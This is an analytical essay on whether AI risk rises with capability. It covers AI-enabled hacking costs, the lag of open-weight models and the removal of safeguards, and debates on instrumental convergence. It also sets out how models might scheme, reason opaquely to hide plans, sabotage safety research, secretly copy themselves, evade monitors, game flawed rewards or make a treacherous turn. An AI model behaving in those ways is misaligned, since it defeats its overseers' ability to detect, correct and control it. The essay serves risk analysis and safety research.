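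Scale is easiest to see in software, where one hacker can run as many copies of a model as the budget allows. One of AISI's tests is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, so $10,000 would pay for about 117 attempts. The simulated network has no defenders trying to stop the attack, so many attempts would fail against well-defended companies, but an attacker who tries 117 companies may need only one success.

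Physical attacks are harder to scale up, since each one needs its own materials and location and someone to carry it out. The argument from scale is therefore strongest for fraud, hacking and propaganda.

Today's autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse to be as cruel as their leaders want. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. He thinks established actors misusing AI to gain or hold power are probably a substantially greater worry than individuals and small groups using it to cause destruction.

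### How a capability spreads

A dangerous capability spreads beyond the company that first develops it. The cost of using it falls, and it soon appears in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

AISI's figures show how quickly the cost of AI hacking can fall. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro came out five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and performed about as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, the average cost at advertised prices was 12.50 dollars for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. The hardware needed to run capable models has also become more ordinary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best AI performance within a year or less.

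Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. On its general capability index, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. AISI and Epoch have measured hacking ability separately.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
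| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests and different models.

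A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the open-weight model that did best in AISI's July tests. AISI compared against models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the April jumps, and warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI but was still far behind the leading US models.

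The true lag may also be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's general index, the lag would be nearly eight months rather than four. However, the post cautions that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

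Even if open-weight models trail closed ones by eight months, they limit what safeguards on closed models can do. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block dangerous answers, ban customers and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options, because users can run private copies and train away the refusals. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January with a dangerous hacking ability and safeguards that never fail. If AISI's estimate holds, an open-weight model with similar ability arrives between May and August. An attacker can then use that model to avoid the closed model's safeguards.

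By October 2026, an open-weight model could do work valuable to an attacker. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Safeguards on the leading model still delay misuse, and defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The delay helps less in biology, where a defence may require organising vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. It also lasts only while every leading developer keeps its safeguards. Amodei says the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors will save money by dropping theirs.

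### Is skill what holds attackers back?

The bottleneck argument fails if a lack of skill was never what limited attacks. Motive may be much scarcer than skill, in which case giving everyone the skill would add few attackers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying there is evidence that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated". This fits poorly with his picture of unskilled loners who would attack if they had help. If educated people with violent aims are fairly common and biological attacks are still rare, perhaps few of them want to carry out that kind of attack.

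The best reply is that an educated person can still lack specialist skill. A capable model could help an engineer who has violent aims but no training in biology. Amodei believed in January 2026 that models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in engineering or a science other than biology through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. On this view, educated people without training in biology are a greater danger than people with no relevant skills at all.

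Attackers might also not use the help available to them. Amodei calls this the best objection and says he has rarely seen it raised. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and lacks the military drama that appeals to many violent people. It might also take months of patient work, which most disturbed people could not sustain even with a model's help. Amodei would bet against such attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible.

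He replies that this is flimsy protection, because motives change and a single success would be enough. Some terrorists are also patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. The invented example partly supports him. Suppose each of the ten specialists has a 1% chance of attempting an attack in any year, and each of the 90 newcomers is ten times less likely to try. Over five years, the chance of at least one attempt is about 40% from the specialists alone and about 61% with the newcomers included. The newcomers' reluctance greatly reduces the added risk but does not remove it. If they were 100 times less likely to try, the combined chance would be only about 42%.

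Criminals and spies have more practical motives, and some of them have already adopted AI. Amodei writes that attackers have carried out AI-led cyberattacks, including large-scale espionage for a state. These cases weaken the objection as it applies to hacking, though they don't show how quickly a typical criminal adopts a new tool. They are also weak evidence about terrorists, who can't measure success in money and may get only one attempt.

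The remaining doubt is whether a lack of knowledge was ever the main obstacle for attackers. In 2023 sceptics argued that everything a model could tell an attacker was already on Google. Amodei replies that this was never true, because web searches do not reveal certain key steps or much of the practical know-how. AISI's work partly supports him, since people without scientific training wrote workable protocols more often with a model than with the internet alone. But carrying out an experiment takes much more than a workable protocol, and the models AISI had tested by October 2025 struggled to complete one common genetic-design task from start to finish.

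Sceptics then argued that models supplied only theory and could not help with the whole process. Amodei replies that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. In the invented example, that would raise the number of capable attackers from 10 to 20 or 30, or fewer if the newcomers lacked hands-on skill.

The argument that lack of skill limits misuse is probably stronger for hacking than for biology. A hacker needs a computer and a network connection, both of which are cheap, so skill is a large part of what separates a would-be hacker from a successful one. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practice as well as skill. Amodei still considers biology the greater danger because an attack there could kill millions.

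## Why misalignment risk is argued to rise with capability

The argument for misalignment can't rely on people with harmful intentions, so it must explain why a more skilled system would be more likely to work against its developer, or would do more damage if it did. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a 2025 post from a nonprofit that studies how to contain misaligned systems, gives three separate mechanisms:

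1. A more capable system is more likely to become seriously misaligned without its developer noticing.
2. People use a more capable system more, and give it wider permissions with less checking.
3. A more capable system is better at gaining power or causing harm if it tries.

In the earlier risk formula, these mostly affect willingness, opportunity and ability respectively. The third also affects severity.

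### Hidden misalignment

The post is about "egregious" misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them. Such a system has to hide its plans to survive training. This is difficult if the model writes out its reasoning in words the developer can read, but easier if it can do opaque reasoning, which happens inside the network and leaves no readable record.

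The author expects opaque reasoning to improve as models do, but concedes that it isn't obvious how it will relate to readable reasoning in future systems. Two expected changes in how developers build models would add to the risk. Developers may get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks, and they may let models pass internal numbers back to themselves instead of words, a design known as neuralese.

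Neither change follows automatically from capability, so this argument relies partly on a prediction about how systems will be engineered. The author thinks that if companies keep the reasoning readable, serious misalignment might become plausible only once systems are very capable and have wide permissions. Overall risk would then be substantially lower.

The mechanism would gain support if stronger models could solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and if strategic deception became more common or harder to detect as they did so. A low count of detected deceptions wouldn't settle the question, because the concern is deception that developers miss. A better test would be to plant hidden goals in models of different strength and see whether auditors find them less often in the stronger ones.

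### More work and wider permissions

The second mechanism is a change in how AI is used, which can raise risk even if the model's behaviour doesn't get worse. When the author wrote, people mostly kept AI out of high-stakes work because it wasn't good enough to be worth using there. They limited what it could do and checked its output wherever a mistake would be expensive. The author expects companies to run powerful systems autonomously and at massive scale, with many actions open to them, because this will be very productive.

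This mechanism is the easiest of the three to check, because companies could publish what permissions their agents have, how long the agents run unattended and what share of their actions a person reviews. It would fail if companies widened permissions only after stricter tests, or kept reviewing the same share of a growing workload. Trust also depends on more than skill, so a company that catches its best model cheating may take permissions away from it.

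### Better at evading control

A system trying to undermine its developer could start while doing its assigned job, for example by slowly weakening the company's computer security or deliberately doing poor safety research. A more capable system might also escape control, for instance by secretly running copies of itself. Taking over the world would be harder still, because even if the company were reckless and escape were easy, the system would then have to out-compete humanity.

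Testers can study sabotage and escape by instructing models to attempt them in a sealed setting. If stronger models succeed more often against the same monitors, the third mechanism holds for those tasks. AISI's self-replication results fit this, although an escaping model would need other skills besides copying itself. Nobody can stage a takeover as an experiment, so that part of the argument rests on reasoning.

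### How steeply the risk might rise

The post quantifies the combined effect of the three mechanisms, measuring capability by how much AI speeds up AI research and risk by the chance of an equally bad AI takeover.

| Effect of AI on the pace of AI research | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 0.25% |
| 10 times as fast | About 5% |
| Full automation, with humans adding little | 25% |

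The 5% is the chance of takeover the author would accept in exchange for getting rid of all the misalignment risks from those systems, including lesser harms. It is not the share of cases in which the author expects a takeover. The figures also assume that the risk is "basically unmitigated", meaning that the company does whatever is useful for other reasons but makes no special effort against misalignment that isn't obvious.

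Ratios of research speeds are meaningful, unlike ratios of scores on Epoch's index, so speed can be used to test whether risk is proportional to capability. Between the first two rows, speed rises 3.3-fold, from 3x to 10x, while risk rises 20-fold, to 5%. If risk had risen in proportion to speed, it would have reached only about 0.8%. Risk rises another fivefold in the last step, to full automation, but the post gives no speed for that stage, so that rise can't be compared with a change in speed.

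Total risk can rise about 20-fold without a dramatic change in any of the three factors multiplied to calculate it. This would happen if the likelihood of misalignment, the number of opportunities systems have to do harm, and the expected damage per attempt each became 2.7 times as large.

These are one person's guesses, not results from a survey or a fitted model, and the author calls them very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems. They are useful as a clear statement of the view that risk does not rise in proportion to capability, but they are not evidence for it.

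The author also expects serious misalignment to become plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the unmitigated risk is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover. In between, a company might have a scheming model that is too weak or too confined to do great damage. This prediction is less likely to hold if models keep reasoning in readable words.

### Intelligence, goals and power

This argument builds on older theory, starting with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent system might have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal, so making a system smarter would not by itself give it better goals.

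The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Developers don't pick goals at random, and a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. A second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to explain why strange goals would be dangerous. Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, and he lists five: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Survival is on the list because a system that has been switched off can't keep pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had reached similar conclusions in 2008, and later writers added power, which covers most of the list.

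Capability matters here because a weak system may not recognise that more resources would help it, or may be unable to get them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin quotes Bostrom's example of a pi calculator that cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Grey and Segerie use the term "treacherous turn" for a system that seems aligned in training but shows different priorities once it is deployed and capable enough.

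The possibility of a treacherous turn would make good behaviour poor evidence of alignment. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. If a schemer would slip up in one test in 100, then 300 clean tests cut that chance to about 0.5%. If a schemer would never slip up, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. The danger is greatest if systems go from harmless to skilled at concealment in one jump. If they improve gradually, clumsy schemers should appear before skilled ones, and developers would have a chance to catch them. Shah and colleagues rely on roughly this kind of gradual progress, though they warn it could still be very fast in calendar time.

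### Better at hitting the wrong target

A system can cause harm without seeking power. Developers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they train the system on a proxy score. This leaves room for specification gaming, in which the system raises its score without doing what the developers intended. The theoretical worry is that a stronger optimiser will find more ways to do this.

A small invented model shows how this could happen. A system looks at some plans, drawn at random, and carries out the one with the highest score. For 999 plans in every 1,000, the score equals the plan's real value, which is somewhere between 0 and 10. The remaining plan is a trick that scores 100 but has a real value of −50. A system that looks at n plans finds at least one trick with probability

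$$1 - 0.999^n$$

| Plans considered | Chance of finding a trick | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 18.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 66.9 | −27.9 |

With more search, the score keeps rising, but the actual value rises and then falls. It rises at first because a weak system mostly finds real improvements. A developer who had tested only the first two systems would correctly conclude that better search was giving better results, but that would not hold for the next two.

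The outcome depends on how bad the tricks are. If a trick were merely worthless, with a real value of 0, the system that considers 1,000 plans would still average 3.7. Developers can also find the tricks before the system does and fix the score, perhaps with help from a capable model. We can't tell from theory alone whether developers or the system will find them first, but experiments on reward hacking can test whether stronger models exploit flawed scores more often.

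### Supervisors who fall behind

People can fix a score only if they notice that it is wrong. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier stopping AI at human level. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between system and supervisor widens, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any human could by intuition. A biologist can't reliably check such a system by judging whether its answers look right.

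A supervisor who can't recognise a bad answer may reward it during training, which teaches the model to produce more of them. The same supervisor may later approve a harmful action when the model is in use. Faster systems are also harder to supervise. Someone who can review 100 actions a day can check everything a slow system does, but only 1% of the actions of a system that takes 10,000 a day.

Shah and colleagues propose using AI to help with supervision, and note that monitoring should benefit from better AI. Supervision then depends on the gap in capability between the system and a team of people and AI helpers, and that gap need not widen. But the helpers have to be trustworthy. In its post, Redwood Research suggests testing which weaker models are unlikely to be scheming, so that developers can trust them to watch stronger ones, though weaker helpers close less of the gap.

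### Does almost any goal lead to power?

Philosophers have criticized instrumental convergence. Gallow begins *Instrumental Divergence* by distinguishing the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. People often conflate the two. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and would probably fail. Predictions about how an AI system will behave depend on the second claim.

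Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent will have desires, treats those desires as a random draw from all possible ones, and works out what a rational agent would choose. Between any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, Gallow finds three biases:

- **Certainty.** The agent leans towards options that leave less to chance. An uncertain option averages many outcomes that the agent likes and dislikes, so it seldom stands out as the best. The effect can be modest. In one illustration with three options, the agent's chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.
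- **Keeping its desires.** In many decisions, an agent that changed its desires would later choose things that it doesn't want now.
- **Later choices.** Suppose the agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow shows that the last bias can work against survival, even though it sounds like a drive for power or survival. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible later choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. In an online discussion, Gallow adds that the bias towards choice favours plans for seeking power while the bias towards certainty counts against them, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. The paper concludes that instrumental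 convergence contains grains of truth but is mostly false. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one of those grains, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Sharadin's objection concerns what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural definition is that it makes success more likely, but more likely than what? After working through several baselines that fail, Sharadin concludes that the comparison must be with a specific alternative. An action φ promotes a goal G, compared with another action ψ, if

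$$P(G \mid \varphi) > P(G \mid \psi)$$

Acquiring extreme resources rather than none helps an agent achieve almost any goal, but few agents will face only those two options. Sharadin rejects the frightening claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

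In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) offer three replies in defense of instrumental convergence. The paper concerns future systems that outperform people at virtually all intellectual work.

They first argue that disempowering humanity would bring such a system large benefits at little cost. Gallow had already objected to this kind of reasoning. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. The objection weakens their argument but doesn't defeat it. Some costs do depend on what the agent wants. For example, losing time for calculating pi is a cost only to an agent that cares about pi. But the chance that a takeover attempt fails depends mainly on the agent's ability, so greater capability should reduce it whatever the agent wants.

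Their second reply is stronger. It distinguishes closed-ended goals, such as buying gum, which an agent can finish, from open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, for which more resources are always useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. If they are right, Sharadin's objection gives little reason to worry less in practice. But their claim is now about the goals that companies will train into their systems, rather than almost any goal, and only evidence about training can support it.

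The third reply is that a system might seek power even when it has a better way to reach its goal. People drink water to stay alive, but they also look after their health in less important ways. Likewise, a system that can do many things at once might gather power while doing its main task. This argument holds only where extra power improves the chance of success enough to justify the drawbacks of seeking it. A system that is already 99.9% sure of finishing its task can raise that chance by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and a small risk of provoking its developer could outweigh that gain.

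They answer Gallow in less detail, in a footnote. They say that Gallow mostly discusses one-off decisions, whereas dangerous cases would involve a series of decisions, and that Gallow's short treatment of such series doesn't contradict the thesis. This reply is inadequate because the Russian roulette case is a series of decisions, and it shows that a preference for keeping options open need not protect the agent's own life.

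*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more precise defence. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that agents with random goals tend to favour power on several versions of this definition. But not every pair of options can be ranked this way. In a case with ten possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, while another lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, with the rest sharing what remains. An agent that would hate only one outcome should take the first option to rule it out, but an agent that would like only one should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. We therefore can't tell which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

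The uncertainty matters less as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected value, no option can be better than absolute power, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems surrounded by strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. On this account, greater capability strengthens the argument when it puts near-total control within reach, which may never happen if a system's rivals keep pace.

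Even then, the agent might not want power badly enough to wipe out every competitor. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power without going that far, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other states.

### Goals or habits

All of these arguments assume an agent that weighs its options and chooses the best. A trained system may instead act on learned habits. In model-free reinforcement learning, a common form, a system learns which actions tend to earn reward in which situations. The reward adjusts the system's parameters but doesn't necessarily become the system's goal. Such a system might acquire resources in one setting and ignore them in another, with no overall goal connecting the two.

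Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this kind of training can still produce a system that plans. The training method determines how the system changes, not what happens inside it when it acts, and planning is a flexible way to solve unfamiliar problems. They expect any generally intelligent system to be able to plan, and so to see that power is useful. Their argument is persuasive about the ability to plan but less so about the tendency to seek power, because a system can plan well on an assigned task without having any lasting goal beyond it.

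They also argue that a system's habits can be dangerous even without planning, because training keeps useful habits and gaining control over resources and people is often useful. They cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. Tarsney points out that such theorems depend on specific assumptions about an agent's goals and the decisions it faces. Habits also depend on what training rewarded. If a system never gained anything by taking control of people, training did not directly reinforce that habit.

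Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept much of this. They call the argument credible but say it would still need extensive empirical evidence to be established. They also acknowledge that misaligned systems with closed-ended goals or loosely connected habits might pose a lower risk of takeover.

Their last argument doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. If superintelligent aliens with the power to enslave or destroy humanity were on their way to Earth, and nobody could predict what they wanted, few people would feel safe, even though the aliens might come in peace. Humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals that ignored human needs would be bad for people if a powerful enough system pursued them. This is a good reason not to build such a system without understanding it. It doesn't show how likely a real system is to have such goals, because developers, unlike people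 waiting for the aliens, can shape and test what they build.

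## Arguments that risk does not follow capability in proportion

Most critics of the link accept that a more capable AI system could do more harm. But they argue that capability alone does not show how much harm to expect, because harm also depends on who controls the system, what attackers could already do, how defenders respond and how well the safeguards work.

### Power and deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because it takes time to invent methods, then to build products with them, and then for people to adopt those products. They write that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can happen.

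Narayanan and Kapoor also call intelligence a "slippery" concept and replace it with capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's surroundings (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Two copies of the same model have the same capability, but a copy that can move money out of a company's bank account has more power than one that can only answer questions. People decide how much power each copy gets, so on this view the danger depends mostly on those decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

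Slow adoption delays risk but doesn't necessarily make it grow more slowly. If hospitals always used models that were five years behind the best ones, their models would still improve as fast as the best ones had five years earlier. The delay is useful because it gives hospitals time to learn from other people's failures. But most causes of slow adoption don't apply to misuse, because a criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval and has no workforce to retrain.

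Narayanan and Kapoor have since separated these two arguments in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a response to a critic named Thompson. Their argument about jobs rests on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse concerns resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They prefer resilience to nonproliferation (keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands), which they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. But they say policymakers must invest heavily in resilience, or they will end up with more onerous and less effective measures. Their reassurance about misuse therefore depends on a policy that governments may not carry out.

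The best reply to the objection is that more capable AI systems often get more power. As Redwood Research argued, people give wider permissions to systems that work well. A system that is good enough at hacking can also gain access nobody meant to give it. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* reports that agents from four leading AI companies broke into hundreds of business and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. Better containment might have stopped them, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but systems become harder to contain as they get better at hacking. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that AI may spread slowly but disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs.

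### What a model adds to existing risk

A second objection is that people blame AI for harm that would have happened anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that only marginal risk should count, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. For open-weight models, they compare against closed models and older technology such as web search. In symbols,

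$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}$$

If criminals empty 1,000 bank accounts with a model's help and would have emptied 950 without it, the model's marginal harm is 50 accounts, even though it played a part in all 1,000 thefts.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that earlier studies didn't clearly assess marginal risk in most cases. They think this explains much of the disagreement about open-weight models, because the studies covered different parts of the question. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework for a complete assessment. The table below applies these steps to the earlier case in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

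| Step | Application to GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal studies a published fix, works out the flaw behind it, and attacks users who don't have the update yet |
| Assess the risk without open models | Skilled people can already do this by hand, and a closed model might help anyone who gets past its safeguards |
| Assess existing defences | Automatic updates limit how long each attack stays useful |
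| Give evidence of marginal risk | The model succeeded for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, but the cost of hiring a human expert is missing |
| Assess how hard the new risk is to defend against | The browser's developers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it |
| State uncertainty and assumptions | A test doesn't show how many users a criminal could reach before they updated |

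How much the model has lowered the price depends heavily on the missing cost. The model has cut the price 20-fold if an expert would charge $20,000 for the same work, but only halved it if an expert would charge $2,000.

Kapoor and colleagues gave automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, because earlier waves of digital technology had already provided evidence about that risk. They made this judgement in February 2024 and expected the risk to change as models and defences changed. GLM-5.3's results are a good reason to repeat the assessment, though they don't show that it was wrong at the time.

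The framework can also hide a trend if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the risk that existed just before its release. Each increase looks small, but after 15 releases the risk has more than doubled. To track how risk changes with capability, researchers would also have to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the risk at the end of 2022.

### Attackers and defenders both improve

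Better models help people fix software flaws as well as exploit them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), their analysis suggests that in cybersecurity, further investment tends to favour attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simple invented model shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender fixes every flaw that the defender finds, so the attacker gets in only by finding one that the defender missed. The chance of this is

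$$1 - (1 - p(1-p))^{10}$$

| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | Attack succeeds if the defender is equally good | Attack succeeds if the defender stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99.9% |

Risk rises and then falls as capability grows, provided the defender keeps up with the attacker. Most flaws are still there for the attacker to discover when both are weak, but by the time both are very good, the defender has fixed nearly everything the attacker could use.

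The last column shows what happens when the defender doesn't invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* likewise argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A software company with an excellent model may fix every flaw in its product, but a small hospital that never installs the update gets no benefit.

The pattern also varies by technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles likely to favour attackers. It suggests that biology may also favour attackers, because even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity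 and that AI may increase it.

Defenders may also have better models than attackers, but that advantage could disappear if further improvements come to add little to a particular task. An attacker with last year's model can then do about as well as a defender with this year's, and the outcome depends on whether the task itself favours attack or defence.

### Time to adapt

When only a few closed models have a dangerous capability, even temporarily, defenders have some time to prepare before it spreads. If society can adapt in that time, harm need not rise in proportion to the spread.

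*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes adaptation from measures that limit which capabilities developers create or how those capabilities spread. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and changes other parts of society to reduce the harm. Limits become harder to rely on as the cost of building advanced AI falls, and they also block beneficial uses. The paper recommends using both, which makes sense because limits can give society time to adapt.

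Defenders vary widely in how much time they need to prepare. If six months pass before a capability spreads, a software company that needs three months to fix its products can finish early, but a health authority that needs 18 months to prepare for a new kind of attack would be exposed for a year. If that delay shrank to three months, the company would finish just in time and the authority would be exposed for 15 months.

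This makes adaptation a stronger objection for hacking than for biological weapons. The objection also assumes that people use the delay to prepare. A company that starts fixing its products only after the first attack does not benefit from the delay, and when progress is rapid, the next dangerous capability can arrive before defenders have dealt with the last one.

### Fewer mistakes

Shah and colleagues think better capabilities help to prevent mistakes, which is another reason to doubt that total risk must rise. In their power-grid example, a more capable system might learn from the records that a line needed maintenance and route electricity around it.

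Greater capability can change the category of a harm without reducing it. A better system may know that an action will overload the line, but this knowledge prevents the damage only if the system acts on it. If the system knowingly overloads the line anyway, the damage is the same and the cause is now misalignment.

Total harm can also fall for a while before it rises. In this invented example, each upgrade cuts harm from mistakes by two-thirds and doubles harm from misuse and misalignment.

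| Harm a year, in millions of dollars | Mistakes | Misuse | Misalignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| After one upgrade | 30 | 16 | 4 | 50 |
| After two upgrades | 10 | 32 | 8 | 50 |
| After three upgrades | 3 | 64 | 16 | 83 |

The first upgrade halves total harm, but it would be wrong to expect the same of the next two. This pattern depends on mistakes causing most of the harm at the start. If misuse caused most of it instead, total harm might rise from the first upgrade onward.

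The objection matters less for severe harm, which Shah and colleagues expect to come mostly from the other two categories. But mistakes can become more serious if many organisations rely on the same model. Kapoor and colleagues call this a monoculture, in which many products share the same weaknesses. They compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put huge numbers of computers at risk because so many used processors from the same makers.

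A better AI model can lower expected harm but make the worst plausible year far worse if many organizations rely on it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. About ten hospitals will have a fault each year. If they all switch to one better model with a 0.1% chance of a fault, the expected number of hospitals affected falls to one a year, but any fault now hits all 1,000 at once.

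### Safeguards and access

An attacker needs a model that will help, which may not be the most capable one. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, Harvard's Belfer Center, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its possible causes. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur and two hypothetical scenarios.

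In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, a co-author, defined a major event as a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. He expects the first such event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks the risk is already credible or will be within months or a year or two.

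Casper bases this on what developers can control. The developer of a closed model can combine refusals and monitoring with removing dangerous research from the training data. He thinks these measures together can make a model very secure, though not perfectly so. With an open-weight model, someone can train away the refusals for a few thousand dollars at most. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had explicitly removed the safeguards. In the later interview, Casper put the number at 15,000. He also reported that careful selection of training data made safeguards about ten times harder to remove, but that existing techniques withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining.

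Research on terrorism gives this objection some support. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If these accounts are right, a modest improvement in a free model could add more risk than a large improvement in a model that only vetted customers can use.

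Casper's prediction about the type of model would be false if the first major attack relied on a closed model with good safeguards. But testing the prediction requires defining "poor safeguards" before the attack. Otherwise people could treat the attack itself as proof that the safeguards were poor, and no attack with a closed model could count against the prediction.

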